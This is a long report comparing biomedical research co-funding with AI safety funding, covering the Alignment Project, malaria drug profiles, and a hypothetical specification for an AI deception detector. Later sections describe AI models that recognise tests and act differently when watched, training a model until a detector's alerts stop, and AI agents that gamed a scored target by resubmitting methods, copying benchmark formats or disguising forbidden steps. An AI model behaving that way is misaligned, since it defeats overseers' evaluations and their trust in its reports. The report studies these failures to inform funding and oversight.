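# Where biomedical co-funding fails as a model for funding AI safety research

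## How biomedical and AI safety research are co-funded

Co-funding means that two or more funders of different kinds, such as a government, a charitable foundation and a company, pay for one research programme under shared rules. For decades, governments, foundations and companies have jointly funded biomedical research, including work on malaria medicines, vaccines, maps of protein structure and air pollution. AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, adopted co-funding more recently. The field includes evaluation (finding out what a system can do and how it behaves), security, and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers and users intend). Since 2025, a UK government body has run an alignment research fund with money from governments, philanthropies and technology companies. Two of the contributors, OpenAI and Anthropic, are frontier AI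 companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Biomedical and AI safety research have the same mix of funders, which is a reason to consider copying the biomedical arrangements. But some of those arrangements failed, and whether the others would work for AI safety depends on why they worked in biomedicine.

### Why funders pay together

The most obvious reason to co-fund biomedical research is cost. A late-stage clinical trial tests a treatment on hundreds or thousands of patients, and few foundations could pay for many such trials alone. Governments could, but they are reluctant to pay the full cost of testing a product that a company will later sell.

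Biomedical funders also co-fund research to spread risk. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved, so a foundation that can afford to back only one has about a one-in-ten chance of success. If it joins nine similar funders and they back ten candidates between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, provided the candidates fail independently. The foundation spends the same sum but gives up sole control. If all ten drugs rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease, they will fail together, and co-funding will not have reduced the risk.

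OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026 in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a post on why a company with its own alignment researchers would fund outside ones. The post says that today's dominant methods may stop working as AI systems improve, and that if they do, the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from elsewhere. "Uncorrelated" expresses the proviso that different approaches must fail independently.

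Companies also have resources that researchers cannot easily buy. A drug company has libraries of chemical compounds and the chemists who know them. A frontier AI company has its models and the computing power to experiment on them, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs either. Giving goods or access instead of cash is called an in-kind contribution, and in AI this is usually a pledge of computing power.

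Co-funding also lends legitimacy to both partners. A company that pays scientists directly to study its own product invites suspicion. If it instead pays into a programme run by a government or a respected charity, it gains some of that body's credibility, and the public partner can cite the company's money as evidence that industry takes the problem seriously. This legitimacy can also do harm, because the public partner's name may end up on research that the company has quietly shaped.

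### The working parts of a partnership

Push funding is money that a funder pays in advance for research effort. The standard biomedical example is the grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes to university laboratories. Pull funding is money that a funder promises for a specified result. In 2009, for example, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise purchases of pneumococcal vaccines that met a stated specification. If the research fails, a grant funder loses the money it has spent, whereas a promise to buy leaves the loss with the researchers and their investors. A pull funder must therefore specify exactly what it will pay for, and this requirement also applies to proposals for AI safety prizes and purchase commitments.

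An endpoint is the outcome by which funders and scientists agree in advance to judge a study or programme. RECOVERY, the large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, used death within 28 days. Such an endpoint is hard to dispute afterwards, whatever people hoped the drug would do.

An intermediary is a separate body that takes money from funders and decides which research to support. The Health Effects Institute in Boston takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and independently chooses which air pollution studies to fund. Its closest counterpart in AI is the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists started in 2023.

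A firewall is a set of rules that keeps funders out of the choice, conduct, review and publication of the research they pay for. One failed in a trial of moderate drinking whose main sponsors included beer and spirits companies. The NIH stopped the trial in 2018 after learning that its own staff had courted those companies while the trial was being planned. An intermediary often comes with a firewall but doesn't guarantee one, because a separate body can still let its donors read and rank the proposals.

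### Four conditions

Four features of the biomedical partnerships might explain why some of them delivered and others did not.

1. The funders agreed in advance on a deliverable, something they would all recognise when it arrived. In drug development they often write a target product profile, a specification of what the finished product must do, for whom, how safely and at what price.
2. Somebody stood ready to buy the result. Without a buyer, a successful research programme can end with a product that nobody manufactures.
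3. No sponsor had much to fear from the findings. A drug company that contributes to a malaria programme loses little when one compound fails, whereas a brewer that contributes to a study of alcohol and heart disease may lose customers.
4. There was enough time. A new medicine commonly takes ten years or more, and the disease is still there at the end of them.

None of these conditions is a strict requirement for funding research. Governments have paid for basic biology for generations without a specification or a buyer, so the lack of an endpoint cannot by itself show that AI safety research is unfit for shared funding. The conditions are also linked, since a buyer needs an agreed deliverable to know what to buy. Whether AI safety differs from biomedicine is a separate question for each condition, because a field might lack a buyer and still have sponsors with nothing to fear.

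The test is original to this report, as is much of the comparison between particular biomedical partnerships and AI safety based on it. Neither the UK government nor OpenAI cited a biomedical partnership as a model when announcing the main AI example of co-funding.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is an example of co-funding in AI safety research. It is led by the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. They also offered venture capital for start-ups. It is unclear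 from the announcement whether the credits count towards the £15 million.

Six more backers joined the fund in February 2026 and its total passed £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million that came with the new backers.

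| Kind of backer | From the launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | UK AI Security Institute; Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | The AI Safety Institute of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Philanthropies and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |
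| Companies | Anthropic; Amazon Web Services | OpenAI; Microsoft |

OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft are corporate co-funders, contributing alongside public and philanthropic money. The government published a figure for OpenAI's cash and a ceiling for Amazon's credits, but no amount for Anthropic or Microsoft. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news article from the week of the launch, reports that both Anthropic and Amazon are supplying computing resources.

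Transformer also compared the Alignment Project with other funding in the area. Open Philanthropy, the area's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main funder, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, so the Alignment Project's opening £15 million (about $20 million) was a substantial addition. Yet ARIA, a British public research funder and one of the project's backers, had already committed £59 million to a single programme of its own, Safeguarded AI. Biomedical sums are much larger, with the 2009 vaccine promise roughly forty times the Alignment Project's enlarged total.

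#### Who got the money, and for what

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101, and the fund backed 60 projects in eight countries, or about one in 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average was about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, but official descriptions differ. In February ministers described the sum as "available", while the project's website later described it as awarded to "over 60" projects.

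The Institute picked out three projects to illustrate the range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With most optimisers, it is hard to predict which solution training will reach. The solutions their optimiser reaches should follow a known probability distribution, which might make the result easier to predict and then to steer.

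A theorem about incentives, a working prototype and a faster training run succeed in different ways, so no single endpoint would work for all three. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists acceptable deliverables that include papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes. Each grant has its own milestones and performance measures, but the funders have not agreed on a result for the programme as a whole that would be the equivalent of a licensed malaria drug.

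The grants are also short. The Institute recommended four to six months for projects it pays for directly and six to 24 months for projects across the coalition, both much shorter than the ten years of a drug programme. Short grants may suit a field whose subject keeps changing. The Institute warned in February that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. But short grants also favour questions that a team can answer in a few months.

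The payment rules are strict for research money. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a grant covers all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, software and data licences, minor equipment, travel and some overheads. Recipients are paid monthly in arrears, after reporting against their milestones. Under DSIT's model agreement for its own grants, recipients must also have already paid for the work they claim for, and the department has 30 days to pay a claim after approving it. Advance payment is possible in exceptional circumstances. This is still push funding, because the department pays for the work whether or not it leads to a discovery. But payment in arrears puts some of the financial strain on recipients, and a university can cover a month of salaries more easily than a new non-profit can.

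#### Who chooses

Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which alignment specialists from the Institute, called research sponsors, reviewed against five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (clear outputs with a way to put them to use) and the team's capacity to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about four weeks to improve the proposal. To avoid "advocacy bias", the Institute kept that sponsor off the panel that assessed the full application. A selection board made the final decisions. The Institute's published account of the process does not name the board's members.

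As written, the Alignment Project's rules entitled Anthropic and Amazon Web Services to read and score proposals from the first day. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", with no exception for companies. Applicants also had to let the Institute "and partners" process the data in their application forms, and either the Institute or its partners could remove an applicant who failed the background checks.

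It is not public whether either of them did so, or how much weight the selection board would give a funder's own score. OpenAI is the only corporate co-funder to have addressed the matter. It wrote in its February post that its money did not "influence the existing process" and simply allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. That is plausible for the first round, because funding decisions were due in November 2025 and OpenAI's grant came three months later. But this is the company's account of its own conduct, and it covers only one round. A firewall would be a rule that binds every funder in every round, and the published rules suggest there is none.

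The advisory board has a looser influence. Its seven members are Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Shafi Goldwasser of UC Berkeley, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research (an AI safety research group), Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Marcelo Mattar of New York University. The UK AI Security Institute says on the project's home page that they guide its "direction and research focus", which is different from choosing grants. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer pointed out at the launch, and LawZero, which Bengio founded, is among the grantees. None of this shows that anyone steered money improperly. The Institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first review onwards, and in a field this small it would be hard to assemble a board with no ties to likely applicants or donors. But the Institute has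 not published how it handled these ties, so outsiders cannot check.

#### Publication, ownership and control

Terms in the Alignment Project can vary by funder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that the DSIT agreement is standard and not negotiable, and that other funders may issue different conditions. A project funded by a company or an investment fund may therefore have a contract quite unlike the government's. The DSIT agreement is public, but the other funders' agreements do not appear to be.

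The difference matters most for publication. Applicants asked the UK AI Security Institute whether funders would need to approve papers. The institute replied that it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project, and that venture-backed work might involve commercially sensitive information. It did not guarantee a right to publish, and it told researchers to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results.

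Recipients of government money are in a better position, though not a perfect one. The DSIT agreement doesn't require the department to approve a paper before publication, and research grants can cover the cost of publishing results. But the agreement gives recipients no express right to publish, and it defines confidential information to include anything the parties develop in the course of the funded work. The duty of secrecy covers only confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. Since the recipient owns what it produces, the duty probably doesn't cover its own findings, but a clause saying so would remove the doubt.

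The recipient keeps ownership of the intellectual property and grants the department a free, permanent and worldwide licence to use the results in support of other projects. The department can pass that licence on to others, and nothing in the clause excludes a frontier AI company. This may be an advantage for safety research, because a method that reduces risk does the most good when the companies that train the models use it.

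The department also keeps considerable control over the work. It can change a project's scope or budget on reasonable notice, but the recipient cannot make any changes. It can refuse to let the recipient accept matching funds from others. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice. These may well be routine terms for public money, but they leave researchers exposed to the wishes of a government with its own stake in the results. In both announcements, ministers presented alignment research as a way to build public trust and speed the adoption of AI. Findings that current systems cannot be trusted would serve those aims poorly, at least in the short run.

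#### The second round

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the government both announced that a second round of the Alignment Project fund would open that summer. By mid-August, the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, stated that applications were closed, that the Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", and that it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason. No second round appears to have opened by early October 2026, so the largest co-funded alignment programme has made only one set of awards. Many of those awards will end before researchers know whether there will be another round.

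## Medicines for Malaria Venture and the need for an agreed deliverable

Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, has developed malaria drugs since 1999 without owning a laboratory or a factory. It coordinates the universities and companies that do the work. The Gates Foundation is its largest donor, and its other donors include the British and Swiss governments. Drug companies contribute mostly in kind, with compounds, laboratory work and their chemists' time.

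Most people who need malaria drugs can pay very little for them, so by the 1990s companies had largely stopped looking for new ones. Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) has since helped bring more than ten medicines to patients. Novartis launched Coartem Dispersible, a sweet-tasting tablet for children, with MMV in 2009. GSK and MMV developed tafenoquine, a single-dose drug to prevent relapses, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018.

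### From specification to medicine

MMV writes down what a finished medicine must do before it looks for one. Burrows, Duparc and colleagues (2017), in *New developments in anti-malarial target candidate and product profiles*, set out the requirements in detail. Most of them worked at MMV. Their target product profile describes the treatment that a patient will take. A malaria treatment combines two or more drugs to slow the spread of resistance, so they also wrote target candidate profiles for the individual molecules. Each line of the product profile has a minimum and an ideal. These are the main lines for treating ordinary malaria:

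| | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Cure rate | Over 95% of patients at day 28, and no worse than standard treatment | Over 95% at days 42 to 63, and no worse than standard treatment |
| Dosing | Two or three doses by mouth | One dose by mouth |
| Safety | Few serious side effects, all manageable | No serious side effects and very few minor ones |
| Price per course | Under $3 for adults, under $1 for infants | $1 or less for adults, $0.25 for infants |
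| Shelf life | At least two years | At least five years |
| Resistance | Works against all known strains found in patients | The same |

The price limits come from the existing market, where the most expensive comparable treatment cost $3 and the cheapest $1. For the cure rate, researchers count a treatment as having failed only if parasites present on day 28 survived it. Someone who lives among infected mosquitoes may catch malaria again during a trial, so researchers use a genetic test to distinguish surviving parasites from those that arrived after treatment.

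MMV and its partners next choose candidate molecules. They test each one against resistant parasites, some from patients and some bred in the laboratory, and drop any that don't work. They also look for molecules that stay active in the blood for at least four days. Burrows and colleagues wanted adult doses below 100 milligrams, because the price of a course depends largely on how much drug it contains.

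Once a year, a committee of outside scientists from universities and industry reviews each MMV project's results and advises MMV to continue, change or stop the project. Drug candidates that continue are tested in healthy volunteers, then in small groups of patients, and finally in a large trial against the standard treatment.

A medicines regulator then decides whether doctors may use the drug, and the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether to recommend it. They may want much more evidence than the trials supplied. One MMV-backed combination, Pyramax, briefly raised patients' liver enzymes, and the European regulator allowed repeat treatment without liver tests only after a study of more than 13,000 doses. Burrows and colleagues estimate that getting a drug from discovery to launch takes about 15 years.

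Two of the compounds that had worked in patients by 2017 show how the profile affects decisions. MMV hoped that artefenomel would become part of a single-dose cure. MMV and its partners tried it with piperaquine and later with ferroquine, but neither combination cured 95% of patients, and they gave up on the single-dose treatment. Novartis and MMV developed the other compound, ganaplacide, in combination with an older drug, lumefantrine. In November 2025 Novartis reported that the combination cured 97.4% of patients in a late-stage trial, against 94.0% for the standard treatment. Patients take it once a day for three days, which meets the profile's minimum for dosing but not its ideal.

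### An agreement about when to stop

Burrows and colleagues say that a target product profile provides, at the least, "a shared agreement about what constitutes success", though in a partnership it may matter more to agree on what constitutes failure.

Suppose a single dose of a new drug cures 88% of patients in a trial, and another trial would cost $20 million. A foundation that wants to save as many lives as possible might prefer to spend the money on mosquito nets. A government might want to continue because a minister has already praised the project. The company that supplied the drug might also want to continue because its chemists have worked on it for ten years. These funders could all argue reasonably for months. If they had agreed on a 95% minimum before the first trial, they could stop without settling whose motives should prevail.

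Having many projects also makes it easier for MMV to drop a molecule, because the money can go to the next one and the funders can keep working together on malaria. A partnership with only one project would find the same decision much harder, however clear its profile was.

The specification has changed over time. In 2011, malaria researchers described their ideal as a cure that a health worker could give in a single visit. By 2017, Burrows and colleagues allowed for two- and three-day courses, and they had retired one of the earlier candidate profiles because it relied on an outdated distinction between fast and long-lasting drugs. *Chemoprevention of malaria with long-acting oral and injectable drugs* (El Gaaloul, Tchouatieu and colleagues, 2024) updated the requirements for preventive medicines. A partnership could misuse such revisions to relax the requirements for a drug it favours.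 Publishing each version makes that harder, because outsiders can compare them and question the changes.

To be useful to funders, the profile has to be written before the results come in, and somebody has to be able to tell whether a drug has met it. It can later be revised, or even turn out to be wrong, and still be useful.

### A profile for a deception detector

A tool that detects deception by an AI model is a good candidate for a profile of this kind, because it would be a product with a clear use and deception is widely studied. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) treats deception as a model stating something that it "privately knows to be false when pressured". A tester can check for this roughly by asking the model a question neutrally, asking it again while giving it a reason to lie, and seeing whether the answers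 conflict.

The profile below is hypothetical, with round numbers for illustration.

| Line | Possible minimum | Can funders fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Alerts a human reviewer when a model gives a deceptive answer | Yes, once they agree which kinds of deception count |
| Sensitivity | Catches 95% of deceptive answers | For lies that testers provoke, but not for lies nobody knows about |
| False alarms | Fewer than one in 10,000 honest answers | They can measure the rate, but the right limit depends on how often models deceive |
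| Models covered | Every model that the participating companies offer | Only as a list on a given date |
| Test recognition | Works equally well when the model cannot tell that it is in a test | No |
| Side effects | No measurable loss of general ability | Yes |
| Price | Adds no more than 1% to the cost of running the model | Yes |
| Shelf life | Valid until the model changes | Yes, as a duty to test again |
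| Acceptance | Approval by a named authority | No such authority exists |

Some of this is straightforward. Funders can set a price, and they can borrow a rule for side effects from Chen and colleagues. That rule disqualifies a training method if it clearly worsens a model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the new score lies entirely below the original model's.

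#### Sensitivity and false alarms

A plausible number is not enough in the line for false alarms. If one in 10,000 of a million answers is deceptive, a detector with 95% sensitivity catches 95 of the 100 deceptive answers. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,900 honest answers, reviewers receive 9,999 false alerts. Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine, so reviewers will probably soon stop reading the alerts.

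For half the alerts to be genuine, the detector could produce only 95 false alarms, or about one for every 10,500 honest answers. Testers could be 95% confident that a detector met this limit if it raised no false alarms on about 31,500 honest answers that resembled those in real use.

But if one answer in 100 were deceptive, the detector would catch 9,500 of 10,000 lies, and half its alerts would still be genuine even if it raised false alarms on nearly 1% of honest answers. The acceptable rate of false alarms is about 100 times higher in this case than in the other, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a model in ordinary use. Malaria researchers can estimate how common the disease is by testing people's blood, but estimating how common deception is would first require a working detector.

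Sensitivity has a related problem. Testers know which lies they provoked, so they can calculate what share of them a detector catches. But a lie that a model tells for some other reason, during a week-long software task, may look quite different inside the model. The detector's score on provoked lies is evidence of how well it catches such lies, but the strength of that evidence is a matter of judgement.

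#### The system under test

New AI models arrive every few months, but malaria parasites also change, so this is not a decisive difference from medicine. Researchers could not produce resistance to several types of compound in cultures of a billion parasites. Burrows and colleagues still urged caution, because about 10¹⁹ parasites emerge worldwide each year, ten billion times as many. MMV cannot test a drug against next year's parasites, just as a detector's developers cannot test it on next year's models. MMV tests against known strains instead and keeps looking for new drugs.

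Some evidence suggests that safety methods can carry over between models. When Chen and colleagues applied their best training methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals, the improvements held up. The original models had about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest commercial systems. The result therefore supports a line in the profile about somewhat larger models of a similar kind, but not one about all future models.

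The harder problem is that a model, unlike a parasite, may recognise a test. A model that can tell tests from real use might be honest in one and deceptive in the other, and a detector's test results would then not reflect the model's behaviour in real use. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made larger models more aware of being tested. They list realistic tests that a model would struggle to recognise among the tools researchers still need to develop. Until such tests exist, funders can write the requirement but cannot tell whether a detector meets it.

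This differs from medicine, though it is not unique to AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Investigators caught the company by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be monitoring models in real use, where nobody knows in advance which answers are deceptive.

Developers could also make a good detector less reliable by training a model until the alerts stop. The model may then be honest, or it may deceive in ways the detector no longer picks up. Drug resistance spreads in much the same way, since treatment kills the susceptible parasites and leaves the resistant ones. A sensible profile would therefore require a second detector that developers never use in training.

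No public body licenses deception detectors, so nobody has the authority to settle a dispute over whether one should be accepted. Funders could fill part of this gap by contract. For instance, several companies might agree in advance to accept the verdict of the UK AI Security Institute or another third-party evaluator, although the evaluator would lack a regulator's power to keep a product off the market.

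### Whether the field agrees on progress

The history of AI safety benchmarks gives some reason to doubt that the field can do without product specifications and rely on its researchers to recognise progress when they see it.

In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They gave each of several dozen language models a capability score, the weighted combination of ordinary test results that best accounted for the differences between models. Results on many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, closely followed that score. A company can therefore report better safety on these benchmarks after merely training a more capable model. They call this practice safetywashing. Scores on other benchmarks, including some tests of bias, did not rise with capability.

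One standard measure of whether a model's confidence is appropriate is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability the model gives and what turns out to be true. The score improves when the model's confidence better matches its accuracy, but it also improves when the model becomes more accurate. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the share of correct answers, leaves out much of that second effect. Two teams using different measures could therefore study the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had become safer.

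Researchers responded by designing better measures. In 2025, Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise, so a model that knows very little can still do well. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference the older benchmarks could hide. The 2024 study is a poor guide to what the best benchmarks measure today, but it is still a good reason to check a benchmark before making payment depend on it.

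Better benchmarks still leave out the work that nobody knows how to score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to have AI systems do alignment research and use the results to align their successors. They worry that the research could look convincing but contain a serious mistake that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in a model that they had failed to align. They set aside cases where the systems sabotage the work, or where the systems find no solution and everyone knows it.

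Such a mistake would keep a stopping rule like MMV's from working. MMV can tell that a malaria drug has failed because parasites are still in the patient's blood on day 28, whatever the scientists believe. But if an argument about alignment fails in the way Bowkis and colleagues describe, the project appears to be succeeding, so its funders keep funding it.

Researchers also disagree about what to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and less on problems such as bias, which came to be studied almost entirely at universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes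 issues in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use.

These counts are indirect evidence, since they show what researchers work on, not what they would accept as success. The study also used an OpenAI model to sort the papers, and it argues for more research on deployed systems, the area it finds neglected. Still, a company and a university with such different priorities would find it hard to agree on one profile for AI safety. They might agree on one for a deception detector, just as MMV has separate profiles for treating and preventing malaria.

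### Funding without an endpoint

Funders have supported AI safety research without waiting for an agreed endpoint. In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before and led by Geoffrey Irving, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). According to Pirate Wires (2026), Coefficient's chief executive called it the foundation's biggest grant for technical AI safety. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total and comes from a single funder.

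Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms of the grant. The base is $108 million. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The published conditions do not include any scientific result.

It is hard to see what result could have appeared there. Resolution aims either to make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either outcome would be valuable, but together they cover almost anything a competent team might discover. Irving co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, so he knows the danger of convincing mistakes well. His organisation responds to it by working on theory as well as experiments, because theory offers more ways to check an answer than raising a benchmark score does.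 A mathematician can check a proof, but a funder would need some other way to tell whether the theorem describes a real AI system.

The conditions on the $52 million are sensible because they stop the foundation from giving a new organisation more than it can spend, and they don't require researchers to promise discoveries to be paid. But they don't help anyone decide whether the research is working. Resolution hopes to attract other funders once it can "demonstrate success", and several organisations will then have to agree on what counts as success.

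Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains the foundation's hurry. The foundation reasons that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire, so money today is worth more than money in two years. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

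If that forecast is right, an elaborate process for agreeing on endpoints may not be worthwhile. Coefficient also says moving money is not its goal and that it turns down many good proposals. But it mostly reports progress in the size and speed of its grants. It calls the dollar figures a proxy for how many opportunities it is finding, which measures what goes into the field.

The governments of Canada and Germany have taken a comparable risk in funding LawZero, the non-profit that also holds a grant from the Alignment Project. In September 2026 they announced funding of up to C$300 million. Some press coverage left out "up to", including a BetaKit report that LawZero had secured the full sum. According to LawZero (2026), the money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

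All of it supports one research agenda, Scientist AI, a system that should give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero expects the system to provide guardrails for today's most capable models, speed up scientific discovery and improve understanding of AI's risks. A target product profile for the guardrails could set targets for the share of dangerous actions they block and the share of harmless ones they block by mistake. The announcement contains no such targets or conditions for stopping, though the funding agreements may.

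The ministers also have goals that depend little on whether Scientist AI works. Canada's industry minister spoke of jobs and competitiveness, and Germany's digital minister spoke of technological sovereignty. An office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada would largely meet these goals even if the science failed. Each government could then call the project a success judged by its own goals, and the published plan has no criteria for when to stop.

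Adding a second government also does not reduce the scientific risk, because both governments are backing the same theory. LawZero's philanthropic and corporate backers, including the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the chip maker NVIDIA, share that risk.

### Disputed endpoints in medicine

Biomedical research can be less tidy than the malaria example suggests. Alzheimer's researchers have long argued over amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2021 the US regulator approved the drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid, which the regulator considered reasonably likely to help patients. The regulator's outside advisers had already concluded that the evidence did not show the drug worked. The manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024.

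A later drug, lecanemab, did better, slowing patients' decline by 27% over 18 months compared with a placebo. But the difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors still disagree about whether a patient or a family would notice it. So biomedical researchers can agree on what to measure and still disagree about whether a change in it matters.

This weakens the argument that AI safety is different, since a field can attract shared money for decades while its endpoint remains in doubt. There is still a difference, because lecanemab's critics and defenders can argue about whether 0.45 is too small, and nobody can yet have that argument about Resolution's research or Scientist AI. The amyloid case also shows that funders who want an endpoint badly enough may accept a convenient one. Removing amyloid was easier to measure than helping patients, and a benchmark for deception could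 mislead safety funders in the same way.

### Safety work with measurable targets

Some AI safety programmes do have targets that an outsider can check. The British research funder ARIA originally designed its Safeguarded AI programme around a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only after mathematical checks on the likely consequences. It set aside £18 million for one non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning and paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

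ARIA cancelled that competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so a specialist team looked much less useful, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. A colleague he told asked whether they should stop, and ARIA's chief executive agreed to cancel soon afterwards.

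Funders can make a hard decision to stop without a target product profile. But ARIA was the only funder that had to agree, and it trusted one director's judgement. A coalition of governments, companies and charities would have needed many more conversations, and some of its members might have stood to gain from the cancelled work. The lack of a published stopping rule also hurt the applicants, who had no warning of what would make their proposals pointless.

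The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, restated its purpose in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now builds tools that allow AI systems to produce software and designs with mathematical proofs of their properties. It runs until the end of 2027. Its current call for proposals, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, asks teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles. Each team must prove the software's main security properties in a form that a computer can check, and a separate team then attacks the result.

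That comes close to a target product profile, because it has two pass-or-fail tests: whether the proof passes the checker and whether the attackers find a way in. Ammann acknowledges that some uncertainty remains, because as machines do more of the proving, people must place more of their trust in the specification and its assumptions. Even a perfect proof gives no protection if it proves the wrong property.

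The programme gained this clarity partly by changing its goal. It began by seeking a way to guarantee that a powerful AI acts safely, and it now concentrates on using AI to make critical software secure. The new goal is important, and achieving it would limit the damage that a dangerous AI could do. But a funder who wanted the original goal met should not count progress on the new one as progress towards it.

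Chen and colleagues stay closer to alignment itself. They had AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, search for ways to train ten specified faults out of other models. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault the researchers chose three to five benchmarks in advance and calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each one:

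closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of about 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore gained nothing from improving on one benchmark if it made no progress on another. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden to check whether the improvement was more general.

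The top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent around 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% in a simulated audit of the ten faults, and the version Anthropic released scored 72%.

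These results show that alignment research can have endpoints. They also show that agents given a fixed target may cheat to reach it. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 broke the rules. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. The researchers believe they caught the cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. And agents have no target to work towards when a fault lacks a benchmark because it is new, rare or still too mild.

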